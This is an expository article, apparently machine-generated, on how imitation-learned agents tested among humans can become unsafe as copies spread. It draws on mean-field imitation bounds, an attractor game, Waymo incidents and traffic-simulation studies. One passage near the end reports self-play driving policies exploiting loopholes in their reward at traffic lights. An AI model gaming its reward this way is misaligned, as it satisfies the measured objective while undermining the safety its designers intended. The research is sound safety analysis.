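# What happens when imitators of safe human behavior replace the people they learned from

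## What is copied, what counts as safe, and what changes as imitators spread

In imitation learning, engineers record what people do in many situations and train a program to do the same. Developers have used it for self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs, and they usually test the result among people. For example, the safety record of a car that copies human drivers comes from roads full of human drivers. That record might not hold once the copies make up much of the traffic. The same is true of any automated behavior that developers test among people and then deploy in large numbers.

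A mild case came up in San Francisco in August 2024. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had rented a parking lot beside an apartment building, where its cars waited and recharged between trips. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the cars honked at one another there from July 28, often in the small hours. In *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, Waymo told CBS News that it had recently added a feature that made a car honk if another vehicle reversed too close to it. The company said the feature had worked "great in the city", but it had not expected the feature to trigger so often in its own lots. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* described chain reactions as the cars parked.

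The horns worked as designed. A Waymo honks when another car backs toward it, and on a street that car usually has a human driver, who hears the horn and stops. In the lot, cars back up all night, and the cars honking and the cars reversing are all Waymos with the same rule. The company had to change its software more than once to quiet the lot, and Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, reported that it would also like its cars to be able to identify other Waymos.

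Waymo designed this honking rather than copying it from people. According to Pena, the company's director of product and operations told residents, "We came up with this feature" to reduce collisions, including those in which the Waymo was not at fault. The lot is therefore not evidence about imitation itself, but it clearly shows a behavior that passed its test in one population and went wrong in another, although the car had not changed.

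### How a machine copies, and where the copy goes wrong

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe as turning imitation into ordinary supervised prediction. The records consist of pairs: a situation $x$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it. Training searches a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, meaning rules that give an action for each situation, for the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded actions. With $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each, that is

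$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_h^i)\neq a_h^i\}.$$

The formula has no term for harm, so a wrong prediction on an empty road counts as much as one in front of a pedestrian.

Once a learned policy acts, its own actions affect which situations it meets. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) uses $\rho_\pi(s)$ for how often an agent following policy $\pi$ encounters situation $s$. Training situations are drawn from the demonstrator's $\rho$, while those in use come from the learned policy's $\rho$. The difference is called covariate shift. If a cloned car drifts slightly toward the edge of its lane, where the recorded drivers seldom were, the policy's next action is closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car further from anything in the records. *Physical AI* (2026),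 a survey, describes the same problem in a robot hand whose grasp starts slightly out of line. This is why *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, treats low error on recorded data as necessary but far from sufficient for driving ability. Theorists have bounded how fast such errors can grow. Foster and colleagues note that the same framework covers language models that write text one piece at a time, since each piece the model produces becomes part of the situation for the next.

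So far we have considered only one imitator and its own mistakes. But a driver's situation consists largely of other drivers, and $\rho$ depends on them too.

### Safety of one agent, safety of the whole

Individual safety is how rarely one agent causes or suffers harm in the setting where it was tested. System safety is how rarely harm occurs in the whole population, including harm that no single agent's error explains.

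Whether a behavior is safe depends partly on its surroundings. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall. Her earlier book *Engineering a Safer World* argues that safety is a property of systems and cannot be determined from their components, and gives the Mars Polar Lander as one example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced stray signals, as engineers knew they would. The programmers had been told that signals from the legs meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their specifications.

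Franco and Gershenson (2026) show formally in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that AI agents that can each be proven safe separately may still behave unsafely as a group. Their result establishes that such groups exist, but how often real deployments resemble them is an empirical question. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives a plausible example, in which agents that would not spread misinformation on their own could together produce a cascade that amplifies a false belief.

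Developers still mostly test AI agents one at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that AI systems are built and tested in isolation even though they will soon interact. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) surveyed work that connects AI safety with AI ethics and found that the rarest theme, with six papers, was that showing each system is safe does not show that they are safe together.

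The share, $p$, measures how far imitators have spread. It is the fraction of the population that consists of imitators, or of copies of one controller, and ranges from near 0 to 1. If agents in a large population meet in random pairs, a fraction $p^2$ of encounters are between two imitators. At $p=0.01$, that is one encounter in ten thousand.

Real agents do not mix at random, however, so the share that matters is the one among agents that affect each other, which can differ from the citywide average. Waymo operated hundreds of taxis in San Francisco in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). They were a small fraction of the city's traffic, but they make up nearly all the vehicles in the company's own lot. Clusters also form on ordinary streets. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reported that in December 2025 two Waymos touched at low speed while turning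 around on a dead-end street, and a third could not get past.

### The argument from safe demonstrators

A common argument for trusting an imitator is that the people it learned from were safe and it does what they did, so it is safe too. Stated in full, the argument needs three premises.

1. The demonstrators were safe, in that harm was rare while someone recorded them.
2. The imitator acts as the demonstrators did in the situations that the records contain.
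3. The imitator's surroundings are like those in the records, both in the situations that come up and in how others respond to each action.

The short form leaves out premise 3.

Premise 1 is a claim about a system, because whether one driver's action is safe depends on how other drivers respond. A driver can merge safely into a short gap because the driver behind eases off. A policy cloned from the merging driver copies only the merge, so its safety still depends on whoever is behind it easing off.

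A low training error establishes something close to premise 2. The premise is weakest for near-accidents, where it matters most, because safe people leave few records of them and a policy can do well on average while having learned almost nothing about them.

Premise 3 holds tolerably well for a rare imitator. Its neighbors are the same sort of people as those in the records, they respond to it much as they responded to one another, and they brake when it does something odd. One extra car also hardly changes the traffic. As $p$ rises, each of these conditions becomes less true. The neighbor is more and more often another imitator, and the records contain neither its small errors nor its responses to errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this point about generative adversarial imitation learning, a training method that lets the policy practice in a simulator and so deals with covariate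 shift for a single car among recorded traffic. They argue that the shift returns when the neighboring cars use the same policy, because one vehicle's small error can destabilize the vehicles around it.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes close to proving the safety argument outright. Its learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it leaves the decision to the demonstrator. It therefore asks for help when the models disagree, and it asks less and less over time. Roughly, the theorem is that an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls only slowly as the event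 gets rarer for the demonstrator, and it rises the longer the imitator runs.

The theorem requires that the learner's set of models include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. It also requires that the environment respond to the action taken, regardless of who took it. The theorem compares an imitator with a person in the same environment, which can be almost any environment, including traffic full of other imitators. But the safety record in premise 1 comes from traffic at $p=0$, and nothing in the proof connects that record to a person's safety in traffic full of imitators.

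The argument would hold at every share of imitators if the copying were stricter. Each imitator would have to choose its actions with exactly the probabilities of the person it replaced, after any history, recorded or not. The imitators' random choices would also have to be independent of one another, and people would have to treat imitators no differently from people. Replacing one driver would then leave the probability of every event unchanged, and so would replacing each additional driver, up to $p=1$. If safety does change with the share, at least one of these conditions has failed. The copy may be inexact in situations outside the records, or may not learn where a person would have. Many copies may do the same thing at the same moment, as when Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut. Or people may treat the imitators differently because they are machines.

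### Two drivers at a narrow gap

A copy can match the records and still fail when it interacts with other copies. For example, when two cars approach a stretch of road wide enough for only one, both get through if one goes and the other waits. If both go, they collide or block each other, and if both wait, they lose time. "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" are both equilibria, states in which no agent gains by changing only its own behavior. The road does not favor either, so drivers use cues, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, to decide who goes.

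Now suppose the records contain positions and speeds but no waves. The recorded drivers went first half the time, and a cloned policy reproduces those odds, which is the best it can do from such data. When the clone meets a person, it goes or waits at random, and the person watches and does the opposite. When it meets a copy of itself, both go a quarter of the time. If cars meet at random, both go in $p^2/4$ of encounters: one in 40,000 at $p=0.01$, one in 400 at $p=0.1$, and one in four at $p=1$.

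The figures are invented, and real cars would brake. But the clones follow the same policy whatever their share of the cars, and a trial with only one clone would never produce the failure, however long it ran.

Conventions that work well separately can also cause failures when mixed. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. When paired in simulated scenes, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-4 wrote the training examples from the stated conventions and people then reviewed them, so the experiment tests learning from rules more than learning from records of human driving.

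### Three kinds of evidence

Road traffic supplies much of the evidence on what happens as $p$ rises, but only some of it concerns imitation.

Some studies train a policy on recorded human drivers, then replace more and more of those drivers with it. This can show whether copying errors pass from one imitator to the next. A policy that fails after replacing many drivers may simply be a bad copy, so the useful comparison is between the same policy's results at several shares of traffic.

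Other studies put many identical designed controllers on the road. The main example is adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance system that adjusts speed to keep a set time gap to the car ahead. The honking Waymos are also evidence of this kind. Engineers wrote the ACC rule, so a line of these cars shows the effects of sameness and feedback without any copying error. If a tap on the brakes is amplified as it passes down the line, then a controller that is acceptable in one car can be hazardous in many. A clone of human drivers might amplify it too, depending on how people follow one another and how well the clone captured that behavior.

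A third body of work tests controllers that engineers designed to improve traffic, for instance by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. These experiments can show that a growing share of automated cars improves overall traffic flow, but they give little reason to expect the same from imitators. The controllers help by driving differently from the people around them, and a faithful copy of a human driver would repeat the habits they were built to counteract.

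## How copying errors grow when the surroundings are imitators too

If a car copies human drivers and gets one decision in a hundred wrong, its safety depends on what each mistake leads to. Theorists have worked this out for a single imitator among demonstrators ($p$ near 0) and for a population made up entirely of imitators ($p=1$).

### One imitator among demonstrators

Call the length of a run $H$, counted in steps, and call the situation an agent is in its state. Let $\rho_n^E$ give the fraction of demonstrators in each state at step $n$. (The E stands for "experts", the usual name for demonstrators in this literature.) A cloned policy $\pi^A$ then has a cloning error

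$$\epsilon=\max_n\ \sum_{s}\rho_n^E(s)\,\sum_{a}\big|\pi^A_n(a\mid s)-\pi^E_n(a\mid s)\big| .$$

The inner sum adds the absolute differences in probability over all actions $a$, and the outer sum averages the result over the states $s$ that the demonstrators are in. If an imitator takes the wrong one of two actions 1% of the time, its probability for that action is one percentage point too high and its probability for the other is one point too low, so $\epsilon=0.02$.

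Let $d_n$ measure, in the same way, how far the imitator's chances of being in each state have drifted from the demonstrators' after $n$ steps. Both start with the same chances, so $d_0=0$. Each step adds at most $\epsilon$ of drift, so $d_n\le n\epsilon$, and the drift summed over the run is at most about $H^2\epsilon/2$. If no reward or penalty at a single step is larger than $r_{\max}$, the imitator's total loss compared with the demonstrators is at most $r_{\max}H^2\epsilon$. Doubling the length of the run can therefore quadruple the loss. To apply this to safety, we can set the reward to −1 for every step in a dangerous state, which makes the loss the expected number of extra steps spent in danger.

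*On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) credits the square law to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. The law depends on an action having the same consequences for the imitator as for a demonstrator in the same state. This condition is part of premise 3 of the safety argument, which holds for a lone imitator.

### When everyone uses the copy

Ramponi and colleagues study what happens to this result in a mean-field game, a model with so many identical agents that no single agent affects the population as a whole. The others affect an agent only through $\rho$, the population's distribution over states. An agent in state $s$ that takes action $a$ receives a reward $r(s,a,\rho)$ and moves to its next state with probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s,a,\rho)$. $V(\pi,\rho)$ is the expected total reward of one agent with policy $\pi$ when the population has distribution $\rho$.

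Earlier work on imitation in these games had mostly judged the imitator in a population that stays as the demonstrators left it. Ramponi and colleagues object that in many applications the population itself might adopt the learned policy. They therefore propose the Nash imitation gap,

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)=\max_{\pi'}V\big(\pi',\rho^{(\pi^A)}\big)-V\big(\pi^A,\rho^{(\pi^A)}\big),$$

where $\rho^{(\pi^A)}$ is the population that results when everyone uses $\pi^A$. The gap is the most that one agent could gain by abandoning the imitated policy while everybody else keeps it. At zero, the imitators are in equilibrium.

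Two constants describe how strongly the agents affect one another. If the population's distribution shifts by some amount, rewards change by at most $L_r$ times that amount and the next-state probabilities by at most $L_P$ times it. Suppose first that $L_P=0$. A crowded beach is like this: the crowd makes it less pleasant, but anyone can still walk there. The gap then stays quadratic in the horizon:

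$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le H^2\,(r_{\max}+2L_r)\,\epsilon .$$

On a road, other people also affect where you end up. A driver who does everything right still sits in the jam. For $L_P>0$ the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\Big(H^2r_{\max}+2(1+L_P)^H\,\frac{L_r+r_{\max}}{L_P^2}\Big)\,\epsilon .$$

The exponential comes from one line of the proof, which tracks the population's drift from one step to the next:

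$$d_{n+1}\le d_n+\epsilon+L_P\,d_n .$$

Here $d_n$ covers the agents that were already out of place, and $\epsilon$ covers new mistakes. The last term covers agents that were in the right place and did the right thing, but ended up elsewhere because the population around them had drifted. A lone imitator has no such term, since the demonstrators around it have not drifted. With this term, drift compounds, and $d_n$ can reach $\epsilon\,((1+L_P)^n-1)/L_P$. With $L_P=0.1$, the factor $(1+L_P)^H$ is about 2.6 after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 after 100.

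These are upper bounds. Ramponi and colleagues do not claim that theirs is tight, and they give no matching lower bound. Their bound is clearly loose when $L_P$ is near zero. It divides by $L_P^2$, so it goes to infinity as $L_P$ approaches zero, although the gap at $L_P = 0$ is only quadratic.

The proof also assumes that the demonstrators are in equilibrium, which human drivers may well not be. It uses this assumption only once, to rule out that an agent could already have gained by deviating among the demonstrators. If the demonstrators are only near equilibrium, whatever an agent could have gained that way has to be added to the bound. The same proof also bounds the loss, meaning how much worse an average agent does when everyone is an imitator than when everyone was a demonstrator. The bound on the loss does not need the equilibrium assumption, and the loss is more closely related to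 safety than the gain from deviating is.

### Eight steps of the attractor game

Ramponi and colleagues illustrate their bounds with a small game they call the attractor. It has a good state, where everyone starts, and a bad state that carries a penalty of 1 per step and has no exit. In the good state, an agent can act carefully or carelessly. A careless action leads straight to the bad state. A careful action normally keeps the agent in the good state, but the agent can still move to the bad state with probability $L$ times the fraction of the population already there, capped at 1. In this game, $L$ is the $L_P$ of the bounds. The demonstrators are always careful, so none of them ever enters the bad state.

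Suppose an imitator is careless 1% of the time and $L=1$. Among demonstrators, only its own carelessness can put it in the bad state. It avoids that state for eight steps with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%, so it ends up there about 8% of the time.

Now let everyone be an imitator, and let $q_n$ be the fraction still in the good state after $n$ steps. To be there one step later, an agent has to be there now (probability $q_n$), act carefully (0.99) and escape the pull of the crowd (again $q_n$, since $L=1$). So

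$$q_{n+1}=0.99\,q_n^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q_n=0.99^{\,2^n-1}.$$

After one step, 1% of the population is in the bad state, the same as for the lone imitator. The share rises to 3% after the second step, then to 7%, 14%, 27%, 47%, 72% and 92%. The policy and its error rate are the same in both cases.

While few agents are in trouble, their number roughly doubles at each step, which is the factor $1+L_P$ with $L_P=1$. So the loss can actually grow exponentially, and this growth is not just an artifact of the proof. To bring the all-imitator population down to the lone imitator's 8%, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,200. Over 20 steps, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 5 million to match the lone imitator.

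The table below extends Ramponi and colleagues' game to populations that mix imitators with demonstrators. They did not study such mixtures, so the middle rows are not their results. The rules are unchanged. The crowd influences both types of agent in the same way, and only imitators are ever careless.

| Share of imitators | Imitators in the bad state after 8 steps | Demonstrators in the bad state after 8 steps |
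|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 8% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 73% | 71% |
| near 100% | 92% | 92% |

When imitators make up 5% of the population, an imitator's risk has more than doubled, and the demonstrators' risk has gone from zero to 12% even though their own behavior hasn't changed. Risk rises out of proportion to the imitators' share because a demonstrator dragged down by the crowd pulls on the others just as an imitator does. In this game, the share determines only how many errors start the process, which then grows at the same rate whoever is in the population. Human drivers might instead absorb some errors, for example by braking early, and then the growth rate would also rise as imitators replaced them.

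The game is also harsher than most roads because agents can never leave the bad state. If they instead recovered with some fixed probability at each step, the bad state would spread roughly like an infection, becoming widespread only if agents in it pulled others in faster than they recovered. With $L$ below the recovery probability, a small error rate would leave a small, steady fraction of the population in the bad state. The exponential bound allows for the worst case, and whether a real system comes near it depends on how fast the bad state spreads compared with how fast agents recover.

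### The gap is small where the harm is large

The attractor game also shows that the Nash imitation gap can be a poor measure of harm. Over eight periods, counting the start as the first, an average agent in the all-imitator population spends 1.71 periods in the bad state, against 0.27 for a lone imitator among demonstrators. If one agent in the all-imitator population switched to perfect care, it would still spend 1.52 periods in the bad state, because the crowd's behavior puts careful agents there too. The Nash imitation gap is the amount that agent gains by switching, which is only about 0.18. Ramponi and colleagues' formula for the gap in this game gives 1.71, which is the average agent's loss. By the paper's own definition, the gap is far smaller, and for small error rates it grows only with the square of $H$.

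A population of imitators can therefore be close to equilibrium and still do very badly, with no member able to do much about it alone. The game also shows that the general bound is loose. With these numbers, the bound allows a gap of 11.5, but even an agent that spent every period after the first in the bad state would lose only 7.

The paper's simulations are still informative as measurements of the loss. Ramponi and colleagues computed it for values of $L$ from 0.01 to 2 and horizons from 3 to 100. As $L$ or the horizon increased, the cloning error had to be smaller to keep the loss at a given level.

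### Measuring the error among imitators

The exponential term relates the gap to the cloning error, which developers measure in states that the demonstrators visited. Ramponi and colleagues looked for a different error to control. Adversarial methods, such as the generative adversarial imitation learning mentioned earlier, compare how often the policy in training and the demonstrators visit each state and take each action there. For a single agent, this improves the bound from quadratic to linear in $H$. In a population, the result also depends on who else is in the environment during training.

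If the others are demonstrators, the exponential term remains. The policy learns to behave well in a population that will no longer exist once everyone adopts it. But if everyone in the environment runs the policy under training, and $\epsilon'$ is the largest mismatch at any step between that population and the demonstrators', then

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\big((2L_r+r_{\max})H+3L_P\,r_{\max}H^2\big)\,\epsilon' .$$

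The bound is again quadratic in $H$. The population's drift can no longer compound past $\epsilon'$, which limits it at every step. A single agent's chances of being in each state then shift by at most $L_P\,\epsilon'$ more per step, and adding up these shifts over the run gives the $H^2$.

The better bound does not make the imitators safer, since $\epsilon'$ can be large where $\epsilon$ is tiny. In the attractor game with 1% carelessness, the cloning error is 0.02. The mismatch for an imitator among demonstrators reaches 0.15 by the eighth period, but among imitators only, it is 1.45 out of a maximum of 2. A developer who measured only the cloning error would miss the population's failure, which measuring $\epsilon'$ would reveal.

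Someone has to run a population of imitators, at least in simulation, to obtain that number. Training a policy to reduce it is even harder, because the learner can no longer treat its surroundings as fixed and has to choose a policy for everyone at once. This problem is known as mean-field control. Ramponi and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, extend these results to populations that suffer shared random shocks, such as a political statement that moves a whole financial market. For one imitator among demonstrators, they again find a loss of at most $r_{\max}H^2\epsilon$, without assuming that the environment responds smoothly to the population. For a population made up entirely of imitators, the bound on the gap contains $(1+L_P+L_E)^H$, where $L_E$ measures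 how sharply the agents' policy reacts to changes in the population. Matching behavior inside the imitators' own population again makes the bound quadratic in $H$.

In Lambrecht and Laurière's simulations, imitators that ignored the crowd did worse than those that could see it, although $L_E$ in the exponent might suggest the opposite. In one game, holidaymakers want to be near a beach bar but avoid crowds, while random events displace some of them. Imitators that could not see the crowd learned only the demonstrators' average action, so they started with a larger error, and they did worse in every setting tested. In another game, about people choosing between two nightclubs, the advantage of seeing the crowd was less obvious when a single imitator acted among demonstrators. A test with a single imitator could easily miss a difference that matters once everyone is an imitator.

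### Same results until someone deviates

In the attractor game the loss is large and the gain from deviating is small. The reverse can happen too. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by copying an earlier version of itself. They compare the two versions in two ways. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be driver $i$'s expected result when everyone follows the recommendations $\sigma$, and let $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ be the result when driver $i$ alone departs from them in some way $\phi_i$. With $\sigma_E$ for the original app,

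$$\text{value gap}=\max_i\,\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big],\qquad \text{regret: } R(\sigma)=\max_{i,\,\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The value gap is how much worse the copy does than the original when every driver follows the app. Regret is the most that any one driver could gain by ignoring the app, and the regret gap, $R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$, is how much larger that gain is under the copy than under the original.

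Tang and colleagues prove that a copy can reproduce the recorded behavior exactly, with a value gap of zero, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to $H$. In their example, two agents who follow the original recommendations travel along one chain of states. If the first agent disobeys at the start, both land in a state that never occurs in the records. The original had a recommendation ready for that state which made disobedience unprofitable. The copy has no record of it, and whatever it recommends there may reward the deviator at every later step. More recordings of obedient agents do not help, however many there are. (How people treat someone who breaks a norm can be missing from records in the same way.)

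The problem eases if the demonstrators visit every state at least sometimes. If each state makes up at least a fraction $\beta$ of their experience, Tang and colleagues bound the regret gap of a cloned policy by a constant times $\epsilon uH/\beta$. Here $u$ is roughly the largest loss that a deviation at a single step can cause when the original recommendations guide what follows. But careful demonstrators seldom enter dangerous states, so $\beta$ is small, and Tang and colleagues warn that $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the horizon. They explain that $u$ is small when there are no "car crash" situations from which even the expert could not recover. A safety case has to cover those situations, so it can't assume that $u$ is small.

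Two proposed algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, remove the factor $1/\beta$. MALICE still requires the demonstrators to have visited every state, and it gives more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. BLADES lets the learner create the deviations and ask a demonstrator what to do next.

### How much data it takes

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many recordings a learner needs. Their main results concern games between two players with opposed interests, where the gap measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best replies. For behavior cloning, their bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings and grows with a coefficient $C$. This coefficient measures how much more often states come up when one player switches to a best reply against the learned policy than they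 do in the records. If the switch leads to a state that the records never contain, $C$ is infinite. They constructed a game of this type in which no method can learn an equilibrium from fixed records, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions lead to new states. In their simulations, behavior cloning failed in such a game, while an algorithm that could question the demonstrators succeeded.

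*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), published later that year by much the same group, gives a lower bound. It uses a game with three states, in which the second player chooses whether the game moves to a quiet state or to one where the two play a guessing game. In equilibrium the second player always chooses the quiet state, because the first player is too good at the guessing game. The records therefore never show how the first player plays it. A copy of the first player has to improvise there, so an opponent can profit from choosing the guessing game against the copy, though not against the original. In general, to get the gap down to $g$ from fixed records, any method needs a number of recordings that grows at least as fast as $C_{\max}/g^2$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest value that $C$ can take over all policies. Behavior cloning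 already achieves the $1/g^2$, so no other method working from the same records can improve on that rate. The remedy is again to question the demonstrators, and the paper's new algorithm reduces the number of questions needed from the order of $1/g^8$ to $1/g^2$.

Both papers study small numbers of strategic players, so their lower bounds do not show whether the exponential term is necessary for large populations. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) also treats the mean-field arguments as specific to the mean-field setting.

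*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives bounds for any number of players, $n$. It discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$ per step instead of stopping at a fixed horizon $H$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. When every player is a clone, the loss is at most $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the old square law multiplied by the number of players. This bound is useful for two cars at a junction, but for a thousand cars with $\epsilon=0.02$, $n\epsilon$ is 20 and the bound doesn't rule out any outcome. Mean-field theory avoids the factor $n$, but its bound includes the exponential in $L_P$.

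Bergerault and colleagues also show that a small cloning error guarantees a small gap if each demonstrator's policy is dominant, meaning best for that player whatever the others do. Wearing a seat belt is plausibly dominant, while driving on the right is best only if others do it too. With dominant policies, the gap is at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. If a player's best reply shifts somewhat as the others change, the bound grows with the size of the shift.

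In the attractor game, careful action is dominant, meaning it is never worse than carelessness, whatever the others do. Dominance protects against the temptation to deviate, but it does not keep a large population out of danger. That is why the gap stayed at 0.18 while 92% of the imitators ended up in the bad state.

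## Replacing recorded drivers with imitators in traffic simulation

The attractor game has only two states and does not model roads. To get closer to real traffic, researchers load a recording of a highway or a city junction into a simulator, so that every vehicle starts where it really was. A learned policy controls some of the vehicles, and the rest follow their recorded paths. Several times a second, the policy receives a description of the surroundings of each vehicle it controls and returns that vehicle's next movement. Experimenters can raise the share $p$ by handing over more vehicles while keeping the road and the starting positions the same.

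### From one controlled car to a hundred

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran this experiment in 2018. They used NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle paths from 45 minutes of traffic on each of two American highways, US 101 and Interstate 80. Each run lasted 20 seconds, or 200 steps.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared two policies, both trained in the simulator by generative adversarial imitation learning. They trained the first with one controlled car among cars that replayed recorded driving. For the second, they added ten more controlled cars every 200 rounds of training and used 100 in the final phase, all driven by the same policy.

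The researchers then replaced more and more of the recorded drivers with each policy and measured how far the controlled cars strayed from where the human drivers had been. This error rose rapidly with the number of controlled cars for the policy trained alone, but much more slowly for the policy trained alongside others. With 100 controlled cars, the second policy also collided less, braked hard less often and spent less time off the road.

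So the same policy gets worse as its share of the cars rises, and how fast depends on which drivers it trained alongside. But to compare shares, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured distance from the recording, which is not the same as harm. Other people driving the cars would also have strayed from the original paths, and strayed more as they took over more cars. The collision counts bear directly on safety, but they cover only the 100-car case.

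The group repeated the comparison two years later in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) and got the same result. They also added penalties for collisions, hard braking and leaving the road, and all three became much rarer among the imitators.

### Practice among copies

Later researchers took training drivers together much further with self-play, in which one policy controls every car and learns by trial and error from a reward, such as +1 for reaching a destination and a penalty for a crash. The policy starts out driving at random, and the cars around it improve as it does because it drives them too. A policy trained only this way is not an imitator, since it has learned nothing from records of human behavior, but its results show what copies can do when they have practiced with one another.

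Policies trained by self-play can do very well. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained one for a day on a single graphics processor, using nine-second city scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then let it control all the agents in 10,000 scenes it had not trained on. On average, 0.44% of the agents in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. They report that two leading imitation models of 2024 had collisions in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%, although the people in the recordings almost never did either.

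The self-play figures make the cars' performance look somewhat better than it is, because the simulator removes each car once it reaches its destination. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACER* that this makes a scene easier as it goes on and rewards cars for rushing.

Part of the advantage probably comes from practice at recovering from mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model in a car that starts near the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained by behavior cloning steers too little and drifts off the road. Cars in self-play often get into this position, but recorded drivers rarely do.

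Training a policy among copies of itself does not always help. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that controlled one car and up to ten others during training did about as well on six driving tests as a policy that controlled only one, even though the multi-car policy trained for twice as many updates.

### Among copies and among people

Copies of a policy that drive well together may still drive badly with people. If the reward covers only arriving safely, a policy might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, and its copies would learn to cope with this. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on the map of a real city and found that they exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

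One remedy is to keep self-play close to human driving. In Chang and colleagues' system, SPACeR, a reference model trained on human driving estimates the probability that a person would make each possible movement, and training penalizes the self-play policy for departing from those probabilities. On a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, SPACeR scored 0.741, against 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model in the comparison. Even with a reference model that scored only 0.636, the policy reached 0.732.

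Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human data would be enough. They first trained a behavior clone $\tau$ on a small sample of human driving, froze it, and then trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

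The first term is the usual loss from trial-and-error learning. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the clone's, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.075. The average is over situations $o$ that the policy meets among its own copies, rather than those in the records. According to the theory of imitator populations, this is the kind of error to control, although the clone's action probabilities are themselves guesses in unfamiliar situations.

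The clone, trained on 30 minutes of human data, finished only 37% of its trips among replayed human drivers without a collision or leaving the road. The policy anchored to it finished 97%. That policy apparently got its habits from the human data and most of its skill from roughly 60 years of simulated practice.

The table shows Cornelisse and colleagues' collision rates on 10,000 held-out scenes. SMART is an imitation model that predicts each road user's next short movement. A collision counts as at-fault if the controlled car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it.

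| Policy | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed people | At-fault collisions among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 10 minutes | 11.9% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| SMART | 3 hours | 8.0% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| SMART | 30 hours | 7.7% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | none | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
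| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The policy trained by self-play alone does better among copies of itself than among people because it drives fast and goes through narrow gaps, which only its copies have learned to expect. It finishes a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored policy. Its speed also makes its crashes worse. In 23% of its at-fault collisions, the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour on impact, compared with 2% for the anchored policy.

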